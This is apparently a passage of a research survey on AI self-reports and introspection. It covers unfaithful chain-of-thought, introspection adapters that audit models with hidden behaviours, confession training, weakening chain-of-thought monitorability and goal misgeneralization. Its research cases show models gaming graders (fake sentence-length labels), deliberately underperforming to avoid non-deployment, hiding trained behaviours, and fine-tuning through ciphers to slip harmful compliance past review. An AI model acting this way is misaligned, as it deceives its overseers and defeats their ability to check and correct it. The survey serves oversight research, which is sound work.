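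A reason can pass this test without coming from introspection. A model might infer that it trusted a misleading name from the fact that programmers often do. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices in much the same way. The test shows whether the reason is true, but researchers need other experiments to find out where it came from.

### Biases that models did not mention

The best-known early result was negative. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason step by step before answering. In one version, they reordered the answer choices in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

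The written reasoning supported the biased answers without mentioning the pattern. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". A model correctly connected the phrase with football's 18-yard box when the bias was absent, but with the bias it argued that the phrase was not common in football and concluded that the sentence was implausible, which was option (A).

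Later models trained to reason at length can make the same kind of omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where such models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave answers that demonstrably depended on a hint.

These studies show that a model's account left out a cause, but they don't show why. The model may have had no information about the bias that it could report, or it may have had the information and not mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues did not directly ask the models how much the position of the right answers had affected them.

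### Adding two numbers

A model can also describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and its last digit is 5, it must be 95.

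When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned to add by being trained to predict correct answers, but it had learned to explain addition from text written by people. Ordinary training doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

The model's explanation is false as a description of what the network did, though it could be read as a justification of the kind a teacher gives, since the carrying method does show that 95 is correct. Editing the prompt would not have revealed the mismatch, because both methods give the same answer for any two numbers. Prompt edits show which parts of the input matter, but researchers have to examine the network to find out how it uses them.

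Models can learn to predict the results of some experiments on their own networks. Li and colleagues took activations from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted them into a model while it processed "Paris is the capital of". They trained models to predict whether the output would change, and to what. As in their work on features, a model learned to predict these results for its own network better than other models did. However, the researchers again supplied the activations as part of the question.

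### Reporting preferences that no text describes

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could accurately describe what influenced their decisions when asked directly. A model that says it prefers quiet flats to noisy ones could be right just by guessing that it shares most people's preference. To rule out such common-sense answers, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have random preferences.

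They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly named after fictional characters, and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators, for example. Each choice involved five attributes, and a random weight from −100 to 100 determined how much the character liked or disliked each one. The character always picked the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

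where w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value for it, put on a common scale. With two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −60. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 48 = 24, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 6 = 42. Macbeth chooses the second condo, despite its lower ceilings, because it is much smaller.

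The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights that best explained them. These learned weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models to imagine making a choice as each character and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, which had not learned the random preferences.

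| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the random preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

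The second row is the main result. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, which is far from precise but much better than the original models' guesses. Training on correct reports for half the characters then improved the reports for the other half. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

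The last two rows show how far this training transferred. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters they had not been trained on, so they relied on whatever preferences they already assumed. Their reports still improved considerably. This part of the study does not rule out common sense as an explanation, because a model that assumes a character wants a tasty cereal could use that assumption both to choose the cereal and to describe the choice. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving a negative number to something the character dislikes.

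Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes small condos with high ceilings." The model could use that fact both when choosing and when asked how heavily Macbeth weighs each feature, without monitoring any decision. The use of characters makes this more plausible, because the model may be using theory of mind to describe Macbeth's tastes, as a person might describe a friend's.

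Researchers could distinguish stored knowledge from live monitoring by altering a model's activations to change how much an attribute matters during a single decision, then asking the model about that decision. A model that was monitoring the decision should report the new weight, while one that was recalling a fact about Macbeth should report the old weight, unless the change also altered that fact.

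Even stored knowledge could be useful to a developer, because the models accurately reported something about their behaviour that they had never read and could not have guessed. But the reports describe a standing preference. They don't explain why a model did something unusual on one occasion, which a developer may also need to know.

### Explaining behaviour in real conversations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues studied explanations of individual decisions, using mostly real conversations between users and chatbots. They investigated thousands of behaviours, including the misreading of the `randomNum` function.

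For each prompt, an AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read 30 replies from the model under study and looked for an unexpected behavior in at least 30% of them. It then tried about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collected 30 new replies for each. Another model answered the same yes-or-no question about every reply, such as whether the reply gave the wrong range, so the rates could be compared.

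The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by no more than 15, and left out the rest. The false claims came from ideas the investigator had thought worth testing, so they usually sounded plausible. The researchers also removed claims whose results they could not reproduce, edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours with no concrete cause. For Qwen3-8B, these filters, along with balancing the set so that half the claims were true, cut 4,041 claims to 1,497. The final test therefore covers behaviours with unusually clear causes, and models might do worse on others.

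The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about their own behaviour, then tested them on two kinds of prompt that the training had not targeted. In one, a user described a personal dispute and said who they thought was at fault. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers showed each model its own reply, which agreed with the opinion or hint, and asked it to judge whether it would have answered differently without that opinion or hint. The table shows how often each model said it would have.

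| Model making the judgement | Opinion had mattered | Opinion had not mattered | Hint had mattered | Hint had not mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

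The untrained models mostly gave the same answer whether or not the opinion or hint had influenced them. Qwen3-8B almost always said that it had been influenced, and Qwen3.5-397B usually denied it. The opinion or hint had mattered in exactly half of the cases, so both models were right about half of the time, though the larger one did slightly better on hints. A developer who tested only cases in which a hint had mattered would have thought that the smaller model was almost perfectly honest about its influences.

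Training helped Qwen3-8B most with opinions, where it did better than the far more capable Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still denied most of the influence on its opinions, although it rarely claimed an influence that was not there. Qwen3-8B's training data came from its own investigations of itself, so it could not have improved just by copying a stronger model.

The training also carried over to new behaviours in ordinary conversations, and to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on every set of claims. The models could have generalised this way by learning what usually affects language models, since other models trained on the same data did just as well.

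The models did much worse when they had to explain their behaviour in their own words. After training on full explanations, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and in 82% of those where it had not. It had learned to give that type of explanation without learning when it was true. The larger model did better, citing the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it had not.

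Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The untrained models' explanations did not help. The trained models' explanations improved weak models' predictions but worsened strong models' predictions, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with any of three tools that describe a model's activations. One tool's descriptions often included the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they identified the first as the cause of the second for only 3 of 479 true claims. This may help explain why reasons are harder to report than present states. An activation can show that a model is representing the word "max" without showing what would have happened if the word had been different.

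### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the computation, because the model can use any intermediate result it has already written down. The text is also an account of the computation, and like any other self-report, it can be incomplete or false.

Turpin's example shows that a model's stated reasoning can contribute to its answer and still leave out what shaped that reasoning. The mistaken sentence about Wayne Rooney may have led the model to its answer, but the text did not mention that the order of the answers in the examples had influenced what the model wrote.

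Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by removing some or all of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues argued in 2023 that if the answer stays the same, the reasoning was probably written to fit an answer the model would have given anyway. They found that answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, then less in still larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this test measures faithfulness or mostly how good a model is at the task. A capable model might answer an easy question without writing anything, and still write an accurate account of how it did so.

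Karvonen and colleagues found misleading reasoning in ordinary conversations, without planting any hints. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. The show's fame may still have played some part, which the researchers could test by putting an obscure show first.

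In another case, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, but the model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 replies. In 27 of 30 samples, its reasoning contained nothing about how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson with an invented name, the peaceful portrayal appeared in only 3 of 30 replies. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson seems to have overridden the request without appearing in the reasoning.

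Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, so a developer who does so is not relying on introspection. Introspection matters when the text describes something it does not contain, such as a doubt about an earlier step or the reason for choosing one approach over another. A model could report these things accurately only if it had information about its activations. Models could be trained to write better accounts, but Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could encourage deception. They suggest that training models to describe their own decisions might improve the reasoning without that risk.

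In future, written reasoning may also cover less of what models do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

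In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base models are better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

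More of a model's reasoning would then happen only in its activations, where people cannot read it as text, so accurate self-reports would matter more to developers. They could still test a stated reason by editing the prompt, which does not require written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main experiments with written reasoning switched off.

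## Can models be trained to describe what they have learned to do?

Plunkett and colleagues' models could report preferences they had learned only from examples of choices. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had shown a simpler version of this ability in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned language models on examples of a habit without describing it, and the models could often name the habit when asked.

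### Naming a habit that nobody described

In one of Betley's settings, each training example offered a choice between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller guaranteed sum. The model learned to take the risk every time, but no example called the options risky or safe. Lindsey recounts that when the researchers later asked the model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on code with security flaws could also state that its code was insecure. In a third setting, the model learned to play the game Make Me Say, in which it tries to get the user to say a particular word without using the word itself or revealing its aim.

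Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three settings with open models to find out how small a change to the network would be enough. The smallest LoRA adapter, with a rank of 1, has only 8,192 adjustable numbers for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. They trained a rank-1 adapter in one layer and compared it with a much larger adapter spread over the whole network. They also trained a single steering vector. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their new habit.

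| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The single-layer results are for whichever layer worked best, so they may be slightly too high. Even so, a single steering vector was about as effective as adapters in every layer. The vectors for different habits had little in common, so there seems to be no general "self-awareness" direction that fine-tuning activates. For example, a vector trained on risky choices made a model describe its code as insecure only about 20% of the time.

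Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation of how models can describe what they were fine-tuned to do. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose either risky or safe options and found that the adapter added nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about. When they applied the logit lens to the vector from a cautious model, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They suggest that the model already had a representation of caution from its earlier training, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. Other parts of the network use the same representation, including whatever parts answer questions about the model.

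This makes the report grounded, since removing the vector would change both the choices and the self-description. Lindsey goes further and attributes the ability partly to an introspective mechanism. But a model pushed towards the concept of risk might answer "risk" to a question such as "Do you prefer risk or safety?" just as a model stimulated with "love" says it is thinking about love. It would help to ask the same model how much risk other people or other assistants like to take, because a model that calls everyone risk-seeking hasn't learned much about itself.

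The ability also has limits. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and to avoid them otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but were worse than the original model at reporting that their behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had earlier got better results on this task.

Sometimes a model follows a rule without being able to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients out of its recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but the model's average score for stating the rule fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The reward penalised the ingredients' names in any context, so the model seems to have learned to avoid the words even when it needed them to state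 the rule. Adding examples of correct self-description to the training did not help.

### From questions with known answers to questions without them

If untrained self-description is this unreliable, an obvious remedy is to train models on questions about themselves. Perez and Long made the case for this before most of the experiments were done, in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They wanted to know whether AI systems might have conscious experiences, desires or other morally relevant states. They thought existing models' statements on the subject were worthless as evidence because of how training shapes them.

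They proposed training a model on many questions about itself whose answers researchers can check, such as whether it can do a certain task, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the input most influenced its answer. Researchers would leave whole categories of question out of the training and test the model on those. If a model that had learned to apply concepts such as "uncertainty" to itself could also apply "influenced your answer" without practice, it might be able to apply "desire" too. Researchers would then ask questions whose answers they couldn't check, such as whether the model tries to seek out or avoid anything.

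A model could still answer these questions from general knowledge. Perez and Long therefore suggest training a control model on similar questions that require no introspection, such as how well people do on a certain exam instead of how well the model does. Researchers would compare how often the two models claim to have a desire:

ratio = P(yes after introspection training) / P(yes after control training).

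If the first model answers yes 30% of the time and the control 10%, the ratio is 3, which means introspection training has made the claim more likely. A ratio near 1 would mean that the training had little or no effect on how often the model answers yes.

The approach is weakest where it moves from questions researchers can check to questions they can't. On every training question, the true answer is also the one researchers believe. A model that learned to give the believed answer would therefore do as well in training as one that learned to examine itself, and their answers would differ only on questions researchers can't check. Testing on held-out categories doesn't remove this problem, because researchers know those answers too. Perez and Long say they are not confident the approach will work, and they recommend checking self-reports against the model's internal states.

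Several groups have trained models to report on their internal states, including Rivera and Africa (2026), whom Lederman and Mahowald cite, but evidence on how far such training transfers is mixed at best. Thompson and colleagues trained a model to detect injections, and this hardly improved its control over the concepts it represented. Detecting an injection is also very different from describing a habit, which may not affect the model's activations at all when someone asks about it.

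Training a model to report its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to predict their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Every model became much better at the prediction, but the fine-tuning also changed how readily the models agreed. Researchers should therefore compare a trained model's predictions with its behaviour measured after training. One way to reduce this problem is to put the reporting skill in a separate adapter and attach it only when someone wants a report.

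### One adapter for many models

Goel, Kim and colleagues were the first to train an adapter of this kind, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). They made 4,760 copies of a model, each with a small LoRA addition that made it bring up a different topic only when the user's message began with a particular code. One copy answered a question about language models by comparing them to basketball stars. They then trained a single further adapter on 4,660 of these copies to make each one correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" when the adapter was attached.

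With the adapter, a version based on Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the right topic on the 100 copies held back for testing. It scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the adapter. Another model, which guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The adapter worked without being given the code, and it still worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

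Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that copies of the model had learned. Each adapter was good at its own task but scored no more than 1.25 on the other's. They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suspect that working backwards to a trigger is harder than finding out what it triggers. Similarly, a program may check a password without storing it in readable form, so someone inspecting the program could see what the password unlocks without being able to tell what it is.

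In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this method to a much wider range of behaviours and to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure has four steps.

1. They choose several hundred behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, adding errors when asked to fix spelling, always recommending the cheapest house or playing down the risk of fire.
2. For each behaviour, they instruct the original model to act that way, collect its replies and fine-tune a fresh copy on them without the instruction. They remove replies that don't show the behaviour and, for some categories, rewrite those that describe it openly.
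3. They train one LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, across all the copies. Whichever copy it is attached to, the model should answer general questions about its peculiarities with a correct description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
4. They refine the adapter with preference pairs, so that it favours true reports over invented ones.

In the third step, training minimises this loss:

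L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A).

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the addition that gives copy i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter. x is the question, y is the correct description, and p is the probability that the combined model gives to that description. Training changes only A. For a ten-token description, the loss is about 23 if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, and about 1 if it gives each a probability of 0.9.

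Different copies receive similar questions and share the same adapter. The adapter can't succeed by memorising one answer, so its answers have to depend on Δᵢ, the only difference between the copies. In this sense, the method trains grounding directly.

For the last step, Shenoy and colleagues use behaviours that they kept out of the third. The adapter describes each model copy with one of these behaviours several times, and another model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10. A description that scores at least 7 can serve as the preferred reply, paired with one that scores at least 2 points lower. In other pairs, the true description is preferred to a description of an unrelated behaviour. Training the adapter on these pairs with DPO improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that it was also the contrast between good and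 bad replies that taught models to detect injections.

### How well the adapters work

Shenoy and colleagues' main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or covertly promoting a country's interests. Their makers had also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, used one of several auditing tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. It did so 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals.

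A lead of 6 points over the next-best tool is useful but modest, and ten guesses leave some room for luck. The adapter's own answers are more striking, with at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, even though the makers of those models used different training methods from those used for the adapter's practice copies.

Larger models benefit more from an adapter. With one, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters correctly described new behaviours of familiar kinds 37.7% of the time, and a model with 14 billion did so 77.3% of the time. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider size the most important difference between their work and that of Goel and colleagues.

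Training on more varied behaviours also helped, but mostly with behaviours similar to those in the training. As the number of training categories rose from one to seven, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its accuracy on AuditBench rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% with five categories, then stopped improving. These adapters had not gone through the DPO step and the figures count single answers, so the figures aren't comparable with the 59%. But the gap between 64.4% and 10.0% suggests that developers should expect much weaker results on kinds of behaviour the adapter wasn't trained on.

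An adapter can sometimes detect one part of an unfamiliar behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. Someone with access to a company's fine-tuning service could train such a model without putting any readable harmful text in the training data. A five-guess summary of the adapter's answers identified the problem 57.8% of the time on average, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The answers described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, much as Goel and colleagues' adapter could name a topic but not its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also had partial success with a model that exploits reward models, models that deliberately underperform, and behaviours already present in the original model.

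Much of the ability seems to come from the models themselves. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. The information must already have been in the model, as with the bias vector that improved Gemma's detection of injections. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this shows privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense.

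The adapters' worst fault is inventing behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a model without any of the implanted habits, the adapter tended to report habits from its own training. This is expected, because every practice copy had something to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the correct answer. The mix of training examples can also bias the reports. Adding a category of harmless roles lowered the average rate at which adapters reported AuditBench's more worrying behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. A developer who received an alarming report from an adapter would therefore need to test the model's behaviour before believing the report.

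### Missed habits and invented ones

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured these errors on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and a control without one. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behaviour. For the control, the target was its slight tendency to give thorough answers.

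The introspection adapter averaged 39%, but its results were close to all or nothing. It scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0% on one that switched to French altogether after a code word. When it missed a behaviour completely, it made up another instead of reporting that it had found none. It did this confidently in at least 99% of its answers about the French-switching model and in 59% of its answers across all eight models.

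The adapter's successes may also be less impressive than they look. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how Shenoy and colleagues had probably divided their data. In that reconstruction, which they couldn't confirm, two behaviours that the adapter reported perfectly were in the training portion. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model, though, and the adapter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama might do better.

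Their alternative is to train a new adapter for each model they want to examine, using the data that produced its behaviour. They first compute a direction for the behaviour at several layers:

v = (average activations on the fine-tuning prompts) − (average activations on ordinary prompts).

They record these activations just before the model begins its reply, when it should already be representing what it is about to do. They then train the adapter to answer general questions about the model's habits while its activations point partly in this direction. The loss has three terms:

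L = L_text + λ₁ L_behaviour + λ₂ L_describe.

The first term keeps the answers in the form of a normal self-description. The second is high when the activations don't point far enough along v. The third is needed because a model with "reply in French" active in its network may simply start replying in French. To prevent this, Kutsyk and Zieliński compared activations from replies that mention a style in plain English with activations from replies that adopt it, and they penalise the model for drifting too far towards the latter. All three terms were necessary, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two count.

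This method succeeded on 66% of questions on average, and on at least some questions for every model. The share of answers containing inventions fell to 29%, although independent raters found a smaller improvement than the automated judge did.

An auditor needs the fine-tuning data to use this method, and anyone with the data could read it and guess what the model had learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore tested whether the reports reflect the model or only the data. They applied the method to five versions of the French-switching model saved during training. The model reported the habit on at most 8% of questions when it had barely learned it, and on more than half once it had mostly learned it. The data were the same for every version, so the reports must have depended on what the model had learned.

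Some reports also went beyond the data. One model had learned to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, and this had spread to other questions. The automated judge classified 420 of the new adapter's 500 reports as describing a general tendency to say untrue things, compared with none of the introspection adapter's. However, the raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had called general.

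This method relies less on the model than Shenoy and colleagues' method does. The researchers find the relevant direction themselves, train the network to activate it and let the model put it into words. This is closer to asking the model to translate its own activations than to asking it to examine itself. An auditor may not care about the difference, but success with this method is weak evidence that a model can introspect without such help.

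### Confessions

An adapter describes habits, but a developer may also want to know whether a model cut corners in a particular answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a method for training models to report this. After the model answers, a system message requests a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

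During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

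OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, such as not realising it had made a mistake. Training can make a model more willing to report what it knows, but that doesn't help if it never noticed the error.

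A model might also learn to deceive whatever grades its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. A false denial in its confession might also fool the judge half the time, but if the model confesses, it can show exactly how it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty earns more. When OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge, the model's answers exploited the judge more and more, but the share of failures it confessed rose to nearly 100%.

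This argument works well for admissions, but a claim to have done nothing wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer. If a flaw is too subtle for the judge to find, a false denial earns the same reward as a true one. If a model could predict which flaws the judge would miss, it would have little reason to confess to them. The experiment with the weak judge doesn't test this, because even a weak judge can count the words in a sentence once the confession identifies it. The method is therefore likely to work best on blatant cheating.

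Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. On this test, confessions that counted as complete became less common after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, which is what a developer would most want to know.

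A model could confess without introspection, by rereading its answer and noticing that it broke a rule. Barak and colleagues propose testing whether the model's activations from when it wrote the answer also help, by comparing its confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. If it were no more accurate about its own answers, rereading would be enough to explain its confessions.

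Confession training changes the weights the model uses for all its work, so it could affect more than confessions. Chloe Li and colleagues' self-report fine-tuning, which teaches models to admit factual mistakes and may also lead them to admit hidden objectives, has the same drawback. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an "honest persona" in a LoRA adapter that is off while the model writes its answer and on only for the review. Developers can then make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without changing the answers users receive.

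When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, chance can largely determine whether it does so. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle. Each run began with a model that already reported many of its failures, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, ten runs continued from the same saved point halfway through training and differed only in their later random sampling. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

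Feng and colleagues found that use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when the training examples followed no rule about when to use it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Admissions of failure may also need an explicit incentive throughout training, which OpenAI's method provides. Feng and colleagues instead tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on puzzles it had failed. This made the admissions much more consistent, but the small models solved fewer puzzles.

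## What can self-reports reveal about a system's actual goals?

A model's report about its goals is harder to check than a confession about one answer, which a reader can usually compare with the answer itself. A goal concerns everything a system might do, including in situations it has not yet faced. Researchers therefore have to decide what would make a description of a model's goals true before they can judge its accuracy.

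### What "goal" can mean

If a mouse in a maze keeps heading for the cheese, most people would say, from its behaviour alone, that it wants the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a formal version of this idea, in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its actions are what one would predict if it were pursuing that goal. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the best route scores highest. A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour, so the mouse can have one even if nothing in its brain represents cheese.

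A goal can also be an objective that a system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both kinds of goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved across a grid towards a target square. They recovered a rough map from the model's activations, which included its own position and the target's. They then added a useless key, with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. If asked for its goal, the model would presumably have named the target square given in its instructions and left out the key.

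Developers mostly care about a third sense of "goal", which is whatever best predicts what a system will do in new situations. Past behaviour can be a poor guide to this, and an internal objective matters only if it still controls behaviour in those situations.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how these senses can differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Every successful run was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that fit a system's behaviour in training. When the CoinRun researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

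Only a level that separates the coin from the end can distinguish the two goals. When both goals predict a run equally well, that run leaves their relative probability unchanged, so more runs of the original kind would not have helped. Training on levels that separate the two can also change what the agent learns. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

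A CoinRun agent that could talk and had read the game's manual might well say it was trying to get the coin. That report would fit everything the agent had done so far but would wrongly predict its behavior once the coin moved.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse, for example, might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or claim it for later. However precisely researchers describe a goal, a slightly different one will fit the same behaviour. But developers only need to settle the distinctions that would lead to importantly different actions, and moving the coin settled one of them.

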